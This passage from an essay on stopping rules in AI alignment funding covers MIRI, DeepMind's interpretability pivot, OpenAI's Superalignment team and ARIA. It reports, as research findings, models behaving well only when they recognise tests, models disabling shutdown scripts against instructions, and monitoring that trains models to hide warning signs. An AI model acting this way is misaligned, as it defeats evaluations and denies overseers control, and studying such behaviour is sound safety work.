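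Suppose that the researcher in the invented example is equally likely to be one of three kinds, who privately give the approach a 10%, 30% or 40% chance of being sound. The funder wants to stop when the chance of success per 10 researcher-years falls below 0.4%, but all three kinds would continue until it fell to 0.2%. If the funder can set only one deadline, and there are no partial successes to extend it, the best deadline is 355 researcher-years.

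| Researcher's private estimate | Where the funder would stop, knowing the estimate | Where the researcher would stop without a deadline | Where work stops with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 191 | 191 |
| 30% | 311 | 454 | 355 |
| 40% | 397 | 541 | 355 |

By the funder's standard, the most doubtful researcher works 143 researcher-years too long, despite stopping before the deadline, and the most hopeful one has to stop 42 researcher-years too early. A shorter deadline would reduce the waste on the 30% project but cut the best one even shorter. Guo finds the same pattern in her general model, where pessimists have complete freedom and experiment too much, while the most optimistic researchers experiment too little. The funder also has no reason to change the rule later, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance.

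Logical induction worked much like a success in this model. It raised Open Philanthropy's estimate, and Open Philanthropy extended the funding. Under a strict version of the rule, a new deadline would then have applied. Instead, Open Philanthropy made two more grants without announcing a comparable success. MIRI's decision to quit while it still had money also fits the model, if its leaders had become pessimistic. In that case, Open Philanthropy would have wanted to stop even earlier if it had known what MIRI's leaders knew.

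Guo's model matches MIRI's case poorly in one important respect. The researcher in the model knows more than the funder only at the beginning, and afterwards both see the same successes and failures, whereas most of the hidden information at MIRI came later, as the private work went badly. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) is closer to MIRI's situation, because its biased agent begins as uninformed as the funder and then learns privately. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adds hidden ability and hidden effort, which a funder of theorists would also struggle to observe. None of these models includes an outside deadline, such as the arrival of AGI, that the two sides might estimate differently. MIRI stopped in large part because of such a deadline.

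### What patient funding bought in biology

A funder who can't see much of the work may want to check more often, but frequent checks can push researchers toward safe projects. The best-known evidence comes from biology. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI gave its investigators renewable five-year appointments, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. NIH grants were shorter, tied to specific projects, and hard to renew for scientists with few results.

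Azoulay and his colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and output of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. A funder of long shots should expect more hits and more failures if patient funding leads people to take greater risks.

The comparison can't show that patience alone caused the difference. The study matched scientists on their publication records, but HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work and may spot promise that those records don't show. Its appointments also bring money and prestige. The findings are even harder to apply to alignment theory, because biologists usually learn within a few years whether a result holds up, and other scientists can read and cite it.

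MIRI had much of what HHMI's investigators had, including grants lasting several years and freedom to change its plans. It lacked the expert review at the end, which requires reviewers to see the five years of work they are judging. That review lets HHMI be patient without funding someone forever.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Splitting a grant into stages helps only if each stage can produce evidence. In the invented example, a team of five works for two years, or 10 researcher-years, without a breakthrough, which lowers the chance that the approach is sound only from 20% to 19%. If the team also fails to prove the agreed lemma from the earlier example, the chance falls to 8%, about where the funder should stop. The lemma matters far more than the length of the stage. Open Philanthropy's plan for two years after 2016 named no comparable result.

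Outside review can work even when research is secret, as it did in 2016 when MIRI presented its confidential result to Dewey and Christiano. A funder could ask for the same arrangement every two years, with two reviewers who promise secrecy and report only whether the program met its own predictions. The reviewers would need a long time with the researchers, since the lukewarm reviews came from a quick reading. The process would also take the researchers away from their work. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had spent several times as much effort on the 2016 process as charities that receive a grant for participating usually do, and part of the $500,000 compensated MIRI for that time.

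An exit grant is a last payment that gives a team time to write up its work and find something else to do. Abram Demski lost much of half a year to MIRI's decision and his search for money, and an exit grant would have spared him some of that. Half a year's salary for five people funds 2.5 researcher-years. In the earlier example of a team with a 25% chance of restarting, closing it was expected to lead to 5 researcher-years of relearning, so the grant would save as much research time as it uses if the write-up preserved half of the team's knowledge. For a team that nobody expects to restart, the reasons for a grant are fairness to the staff and what other groups could learn.

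Funders can also pay researchers for a useful account of a failure, covering the designs the team tried and the step where each one broke. Paying for any failure, with or without such an account, would attract people who are likely to fail. A funder could promise at the start that a team which stops early and delivers the account keeps, say, a third of its unspent money. The payment has to be worth less to the researchers than a real chance of success, or they would stop good programs too. Open Philanthropy's general support already removed much of the penalty MIRI faced for stopping. MIRI never produced such an account, but it might have if the last installment had depended on it.

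### Renewal in 2025 and 2026

Private funders of alignment research rarely publish what would make them refuse a renewal, and no current funder seems to have stated its conditions as openly as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI in 2016. Small theory projects mostly have to ask for funding again each time, as Demski and the organizers of the AFFINE seminar have done. In effect they are funded in short stages with no agreed result at the end of each, and donors decide largely on the plan and on trust in the people.

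The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave MIRI $903,000 in 2020, is one of the larger funders. In its grant rounds, several advisers separately estimate how much good each applicant would do with more money, and software combines their estimates into recommendations. Existing grantees apply again alongside new projects, so the fund compares the two, as a funder should when considering how else to use its money. But the process favors applicants that at least one adviser is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. That suits the start of a long shot, when most experts will be doubtful, but it makes stopping harder because one loyal adviser can keep a program going after the others have given up.

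Funding can also end for reasons unrelated to progress. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's grant money, stopped funding several small areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, partly because its leaders had too little time and conviction for them. When a funder withdraws for such a reason, it needs to say so, or other donors may take the lost grant as evidence that the research has failed.

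## Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives up full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, works on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining what an AI model does by examining the numbers inside it. When the team cut back its main line of research in 2025, it published the experiments behind the decision, which MIRI hadn't done when it ended its undisclosed program in 2020.

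The team originally aimed to reverse-engineer a neural network completely. One hope was that people could then check every part of a model and be sure that it wasn't deceiving them. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who still pursues this goal, admits that it might not be possible but defends it as a big bet with a big payoff.

### The main tool

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and changes that list step by step until it can predict the next word. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, because the model represents more concepts than the list has entries. Researchers call this superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) of Anthropic treated superposition as the obstacle his team had to overcome before attempting anything larger.

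A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the packing. It learns a long list of patterns, over 100,000 in some of the Google team's versions, and rewrites each activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, each *f* is the strength of that pattern in this activation, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards a close match and penalizes using many patterns at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern is active and guess what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a question mark. If these patterns were the concepts the model really uses, the rest of reverse-engineering would be much easier.

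Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder's output against. The team spent most of 2024 on autoencoders and judged them by how closely they reproduced the original activations and how few patterns they needed. These scores improved, but in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. A perfect copy would have been very useful, but nobody could say how useful a slightly better imperfect copy was. The team could therefore report steady progress without learning whether the idea behind the method was right, as a theory group can by proving only easy lemmas.

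### The test of March 2025

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a different kind of test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be useful for something that was hard to do without them. They chose detecting when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful, because they thought autoencoders might have an advantage there.

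The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to pick up accidental features of those examples because it can use every number. They expected a detector that used only a few of the autoencoder's patterns to be less prone to this, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

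The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts, using activations from a version of Google's Gemma 2 model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and the test used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts were made to look dangerous, such as ones that quoted a harmful request but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

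On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single pattern from the autoencoder couldn't separate even the training examples properly. A detector using about 20 patterns could, but it did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

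They also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. The probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on prompts like those in the training set, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some information about harmful intent.

Autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the patterns that best separated the two groups of examples responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues fixed this, which probably helped the probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what autoencoders can do. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods of looking for such flaws.

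A reader of the March results objected that the comparison was unfair, because a probe trained on a human definition of harm is almost certain to be the best detector of it, while the autoencoder may have learned the model's own, slightly different concept. The reader suggested testing whether autoencoders could predict what the model would do next. The objection is a good reason not to dismiss the autoencoder's patterns as meaningless, but it is a weaker defense of the effort spent on them, since people mostly want interpretability to detect things they can already name, such as deception.

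### Why the team lowered the method's priority

Smith and colleagues didn't think their own results alone justified a change. They also cited work by others in which autoencoders had performed disappointingly at different kinds of detection, making models forget dangerous knowledge, and steering a model's behavior. They wrote that they could learn little from any single failure, but that if the method were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find a task where it clearly outperformed other methods.

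Bayes' rule supports this reasoning. Suppose a transformative method would beat simple ones on half of the tasks that seemed to suit it, and a merely useful one would do so on a fifth. One loss multiplies the odds that the method is transformative by 0.625 (50% divided by 80%), which lowers a 50% chance to 38%. Four losses in a row would lower the same 50% chance to 13%. The true drop should be somewhat smaller because the results weren't fully independent. For example, Nanda and Rajamanoharan are also among Kantamneni's co-authors.

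That overlap doesn't suggest a bias against the method. Kantamneni's group wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had really wanted autoencoders to win. They had repeatedly believed promising results, but each time the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong, simple method to compare against.

The team therefore stopped most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". It kept them as a tool for exploring models and data, and said that the field had probably invested too much in them. It also said that a particularly important and tractable idea, or significant progress on the method's core flaws, might lead it to resume the research.

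Smith and colleagues didn't know why the method had performed worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may, but the autoencoder learns those concepts badly. If the cause was poor training, someone might still fix it. Soares was equally unsure why MIRI had failed in 2020. The Google team could act without knowing the cause because a method that needed less compute already worked better.

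Later evidence supports the team's distrust of its old scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A lab could have spent years increasing the share of variation explained and still missed nearly all the true features.

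### The pragmatic turn

In early December 2025, the team also gave up the larger goal of complete reverse-engineering. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would instead work directly on problems that have to be solved for AGI to go well.

Some of the team's reasons were problems with full reverse-engineering. Autoencoders still left out a lot, and larger ones hadn't solved this. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, so it is hard to tell what the disabled part did. People also now use models as agents that work through long chains of steps, which are far harder to trace than a single prediction.

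The team thinks the best argument for the change is that the new approach looks more useful. Models now behave in ways that safety researchers could once only speculate about. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it measured no misaligned behavior, because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, roughly "you are being tested" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

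Google's team concluded that researchers can fix a safety test with very little understanding of the model. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, though researchers had hoped they would isolate concepts more cleanly. The team acknowledges that the example has a weakness, since the subtracted direction might itself have contained something that made the model misbehave, although they don't think it did.

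The team also considered how soon AGI might arrive. It is unsure, but thinks two to five years is plausible enough that it especially values work that would pay off by then. Unlike MIRI's leaders in 2020, it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because researchers make faster progress when they regularly test their work.

### Stopping rules for small projects

Under the team's new rules, each project needs a "North Star" (an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well) and a proxy task (a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal). Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. They should keep checking that the task measures real progress, because a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would pass an easy test and miss serious deception.

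Some projects begin from curiosity instead, and the team gives these a time limit, ideally two weeks. During that time, researchers can follow whatever interests them, though they should stop every few days to ask what they have found. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that would show their insight is real. It can be as simple as predicting the effect of a change to the model and checking the prediction. If they can't find such a task, they should drop the project or take at most one extension, also of fixed length.

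The two-week limit makes sense if good ideas usually show promise early. Suppose one research direction in ten is good, and a good one has a 60% chance of showing promise within two weeks. A researcher who gives each direction two weeks can try 26 in a year and will spot about 1.6 good ones. A researcher who gives each direction 13 weeks can try only four and will spot about 0.4, assuming that 13 weeks is almost always enough to recognize a good one. But if a good direction has only a 5% chance of showing promise within two weeks, the quick researcher will spot about 0.13 a year, a third as many as the patient one.

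Agent foundations is probably closer to the second case. The team accepts that some subjects, such as designing new kinds of neural network, need a longer limit. It also lets researchers spend many two-week periods on one hard problem, as long as they try a new approach each time.

The last rule is to try simple methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a linear probe, and to build something complicated only after these have failed. Researchers who propose a new method must compare it with the simple ones.

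The team's study of shutdown resistance shows how this works. A model solving math problems on a computer learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team's ultimate goal was to be able to tell whether behavior that looks misaligned really is.

Examining the inside of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the large Google model in the study, would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers first read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. They predicted that a clearer instruction would change its behavior. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they ended the study without using any interpretability tools.

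They answered their own question well, at least for Gemini. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The Gemini study also didn't address MIRI's question about corrigibility, since a model that complies when its orders are clear may still have an incentive to prevent its shutdown.

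The team's two-week limit, with one two-week extension, might have ended one of its own example projects too soon. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wanted to understand the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a single direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. That gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to jailbreak.

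Google's team thinks Lindsey's group can relax the rules because it gets early access to new models, where discoveries are easier, and has unusually good research taste. Early access is easy to verify, but taste is a riskier reason to make an exception, since most teams stuck on an unproductive line of research believe they have it.

### The case for the ambitious goal

Four days after the team's announcement, Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* to defend the goal of fully understanding models. He compares simple experiments on a model to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each one gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. He expects full understanding to matter most when developers can't learn what they need from a model's behavior, for example when it may be scheming against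 them.

He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, but people who understand why it works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail.

Gao agrees that research needs feedback but says that ambitious work already has it. Researchers can isolate the part of a network, or circuit, that they think produces a behavior, disable everything else, and see whether the behavior survives. In 2022 researchers found the circuit for the simple skill of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". It contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, it did this by training new models to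 be easy to interpret, which is a different task from interpreting the models that companies sell.

Gao and the Google team disagree about how to measure progress. The team wants ambitious research judged by its results on practical tasks, because it spent 2024 improving scores that turned out to mean little. Gao's test of a circuit is stricter than those scores, but nobody knows how well a method has to do on it before it helps with a real safety problem. He offers two milestones that outsiders could check, first a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, which is very small) and then one of GPT-2. If his field reached neither within several years, its backers would have a reason to reconsider.

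A commenter on Gao's post said that full understanding is impossible, because an AI system absorbs much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model. If Gao would settle for strong but imperfect explanations, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter was more worried about the pragmatic methods, because developers who train a model against a warning signal also teach it to hide the signal, so methods based on such signals may only work for a while.

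### Whether proxy tasks filter out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the team's approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Its researchers do the hard work of working with models' internals, but have to compete with people who don't. He expects only projects that improve a metric to survive, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. He thinks researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving metrics.

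The team's rules partly address this. A new method must be compared with simple ones, but for a project that contributes an explanation, a surprising prediction that comes true is mostly enough. Proxy tasks can also measure understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. Still, small insights usually produce testable predictions sooner than deep ones, so a two-week deadline probably favors small insights.

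A commenter on the announcement, apparently Richard Ngo, objected to planning research by its expected impact at all. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that could work within ten years. Another commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March results, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right if most progress is incremental but the largest advances are not.

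David Bau, whose university lab studies the insides of language models, used Galileo to make a similar point in a talk that December, published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He recalled that Venetian glassmakers made spectacles, and that Galileo impressed the city's senators by using a telescope to spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use. A reader objected that Galileo had been struggling with the great questions of astronomy for years, so his curiosity had a purpose. Bau agreed and revised the text. Like Ngo's examples, this one was chosen after it was known to be a success.

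In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a better example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to all its other processes, and asked whether language models do something similar. Their method measures how much a small change in an activation affects the model's chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This shows which words the activation makes the model more likely to produce, even if it never produces them.

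Gurnee and colleagues found that much of the model's reasoning depends on these unspoken words. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French but kept writing in Spanish. When they suppressed all of these words, the model stayed fluent but struggled with more complex reasoning. The method also helps with safety testing. Words such as "fake" sometimes appeared when a model recognized a test, and removing them could expose hidden bad behavior.

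This project supports Ngo and Bau, because a team that had to start from a proxy task would probably not have chosen it. It gives less support to the goal of complete understanding. The method mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token (a word or part of a word), and its inventors call it approximate and incomplete. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists whose theory inspired it, write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these representations account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. The same collection includes a commentary by Nanda, who repeated some of the experiments on a model with public weights.

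### The team's replies

The team used the announcement to answer objections it expected. On whether it was just giving up, it wrote, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes", but said it had wanted full understanding only as a means of making AGI safe and thought it had found a better one. It also acknowledged that it might be trading breakthroughs for quick wins, and said its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do.

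The team thought some of the field should continue such research, but expected too many people to choose it because they enjoy it. It was less sure that too many were attempting full reverse-engineering, because this was hard to judge.

The team also denied that it had changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, saying it has a lot of freedom to choose its work. Employees would probably say this even if it were false. Better evidence for the denial is that researchers outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had already made similar arguments.

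### Why this decision was easier to defend than MIRI's

The team could compare sparse autoencoders with another method on the same task and data, and so measure how much worse they performed. MIRI had no comparable method against which to measure its undisclosed research. The Google team also described its data and methods, and admitted which of its predictions had been wrong. A funder who doubts its conclusion can repeat much of the experiment because the Gemma model is public, whereas MIRI's donors had to trust its leaders.

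The same staff also had useful work to move to, whereas MIRI's leaders had none ready in 2020. People who know how to examine activations can train probes, steer models away from recognizing tests, and investigate strange behavior. One of the new projects came from the failed comparison, which showed that probes, which take little compute, might be good enough to monitor AI systems for harmful requests.

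These advantages apply mainly to the March decision about the tool. The December decision about the goal rests on judgment, much as MIRI's did. The team wrote that it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment, and no experiment has shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible. If the team is wrong, though, its mistake would do less harm than a mistake by MIRI. Gao's group at OpenAI is still working on the problem and publishing its results, and the Google team can return to it if those results are good enough. By contrast, only a handful of people work on agent foundations.

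## OpenAI's Superalignment team and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers changed their own program after disappointing experiments. OpenAI and the UK research agency ARIA each stopped publicly scheduled work for reasons other than poor results. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan, and ARIA canceled the machine learning part of its Safeguarded AI program before choosing anyone to do it.

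### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI also committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

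OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" but said it was optimistic, so by its own account Superalignment wasn't quite a long shot. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, praised the commitment of resources but was deeply skeptical that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

OpenAI expected the usual training methods, which depend on people judging what a model does, to fail once models did things that people couldn't judge. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to run such systems to align more capable ones. The team would first need to find a way to train this automated researcher on tasks too hard for people to check, partly by using other AI systems as judges. It would then search the model automatically for bad behavior and suspicious internal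 workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods caught them.

The last step could have given outsiders a clear result, because a method that misses a model trained to misbehave has failed. OpenAI also defined success as evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. But the announcement set no intermediate goals with dates, so outsiders could not have told after one year whether the team was on schedule.

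According to the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team released a paper in December 2023 on early experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. This covered only a small part of the plan, but it was encouraging.

### The end of the Superalignment team

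In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources say that Sutskever never came back to work and had no further part in running the team. He formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

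Leike's reasons for leaving OpenAI were about the company. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He was still optimistic about alignment in 2026, so he probably didn't leave because he thought the research was hopeless.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. That is the closest the company came to a scientific reason, but it is a poor match for the team's work, because Superalignment was an experimental program that planned to use existing models. In the posts Kahn quotes, neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned a failed experiment or a better approach to the same problem.

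About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short from the beginning. If so, the fight can't explain the whole shortage, but both accounts describe a struggle over resources and influence inside OpenAI.

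All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Employees who criticized the company after leaving could lose their equity under its exit agreements. This explains the anonymity, but it may also mean that only the angriest people were willing to talk. Techzine's later *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*, supports their main point. It reports that four employees put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%.

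Even with that figure, it is unclear whether OpenAI was behind on its promise. The company had committed 20% over four years, and one source told Kahn that nobody explained how it would divide this up. Spread evenly, the commitment would have come to about 4% in the team's ten months. If the 1 to 2% is a share of the same computing power, the team got between a quarter and a half of that 4%. But the source said the promise could also have meant 1 or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, in which case OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing and still claimed to be on schedule.

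The fight was about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, that accused him of deceiving and manipulating people. Fair or not, the accusations were unrelated to whether a weak model can supervise a strong one.

### ARIA's plan for mathematical guarantees

*Safeguarded AI*, the plan Dalrymple (2024) wrote as the program's director, starts from the problem that companies can test a model on only a limited number of prompts. If testers find a failure, they know the model is unsafe, but if they find none, they have learned little about the prompts they didn't try. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition, though he acknowledged that people commonly considered this impossible or impractical. One of his examples is a proof that the chance of an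 AI controller harming somebody who would have been safe if it had done nothing is below 1 in 10,000.

He proposed to get such guarantees with a "gatekeeper". For a power grid, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and an exact statement of what counts as safe.
2. Developers train an AI controller for the grid in a way that makes its behavior easier to prove things about.
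3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the safety statement, and a small, simple program checks the proof.
4. The operator uses the controller only if the proof passes.

The checker would reject a false proof, so people don't need to trust the AI that finds the proof. They still need to trust the model of the grid, because a correct proof offers no protection from a danger the model leaves out. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

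ARIA gave the program £59 million and divided it into three parts, each meant to address a common objection. The first would build the mathematical language and software, to address the objection that nobody can define safety precisely in the real world. The second would do the machine learning, to address the objection that provably safe AI could never compete with ordinary AI. The third would deploy a safeguarded system in a field such as energy or clinical trials, to show that organizations would use one.

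Dalrymple's largest hope was that competing developers would agree to use their most powerful systems only inside such safeguards. He thought this might happen if researchers around the world came to agree that the approach was feasible within 15 years and would deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

ARIA released its funding in stages. Innovate UK's notice about the first call, *Safeguarded AI*, lists up to £3.5 million for mathematical theory in the first year, split among 10 to 16 awards. The funded researchers could change problems every few months as they learned more.

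The machine learning part had a stricter schedule. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), published in April, invited teams to apply for a short first phase to develop full proposals. In June ARIA opened the second phase, a single award of £18 million to a nonprofit that would do all the machine learning from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to propose technical milestones and measures of progress, and predict how those measures would change over the two years. They also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA also listed dates for the rest of the program, including the end of 2027 for working products or real pilots.

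### What ARIA canceled, and why

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple says that close to the application deadline he told two colleagues he would more likely than not choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible, but he soon agreed, and so did the chief executive.

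His reason was that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected when he designed the program. He now thought many of the abilities the nonprofit would have developed would soon arrive without ARIA's help. This is a good reason to stop even if the team would have done excellent work. Suppose a funded team has a 60% chance of building a certain proof-finding tool by the end of 2027. If AI companies have a 10% chance of building one anyway, funding the team raises the overall chance from 10% to 64%, assuming the two efforts succeed or fail independently. If the companies' chance is 80%, funding the team raises it only from 80% to 92%. The team's contribution falls from 54 percentage points to 12, even though its chance of success is the same.

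The argument is weaker for some parts of the work. AI companies have their own reasons to build systems that find proofs, but fewer reasons to train controllers whose properties are easy to prove. They also have little reason to create the nonprofit ARIA had asked for in the same call, with a board devoted to the public interest and very strong security.

In 2026 ARIA also changed the applications part of the program. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA will concentrate on cybersecurity and will not hold its planned second call for uses in physical systems such as energy networks. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would keep the riskiest AI off the open market, but ARIA says this has not happened.

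| Part of the program | Original plan | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical language and tools | Open-source software for writing models and checking proofs | Continued it, with a larger budget and wider goals |
| Machine learning | £18 million to one nonprofit for 2026 and 2027 | Canceled it in 2025 and moved the money to the tools |
| Applications | Safeguarded AI products in two to four fields | Let the first projects finish, dropped the second phase, and turned to cybersecurity |

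Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, for example by using AI to prove that important software is secure. ARIA had said in November that its conviction in the original vision was unchanged. But that vision included persuading the world to keep powerful AI behind safeguards, which the new plan no longer counts on, so ARIA changed the program's goal as well as how it spends its money.

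ARIA's forecast about AI looks reasonable so far. As an example of progress, Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. This is good evidence that AI can write software, but not that it can prove a neural network will run a power grid safely. The focus on cybersecurity also suits ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who previously led an American program on provably secure software. ARIA doesn't give her background as a reason for the change, and outsiders can't tell whether it played a part.

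### Who has to keep to the schedule

Both schedules placed more obligations on the researchers than on the organizations paying them. Sutskever and Leike had publicly taken on a problem with a four-year deadline, while OpenAI decided every quarter how much computing power they would get. ARIA wanted its nonprofit to report every quarter against agreed milestones, but could cancel the award after one conversation. On its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says it may also make no awards in a given round of its current cybersecurity call, pause the call, or close it early.

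An organization needs some freedom of this kind, or it would have to keep paying for work that events had made pointless. But when it uses that freedom matters a great deal to the researchers. ARIA stopped between phases, before work on the main project had started, and left its contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged. The applicants lost the time they had spent on proposals of 30 to 50 pages. OpenAI broke up a working team, and much of the knowledge its members had built up together was lost.

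Researchers can protect themselves a little by asking funders to commit to amounts by specific dates instead of a total. A pledge of "5% a year for four years" would have let them see within months whether OpenAI was keeping its word. Money from a second funder helps only if that funder would stay after the first one left. The £3.6 million that ARIA wanted applicants to raise could depend on ARIA's own award, so a nonprofit relying on such promises would have lost that money along with ARIA's.

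### What outsiders can learn from each ending

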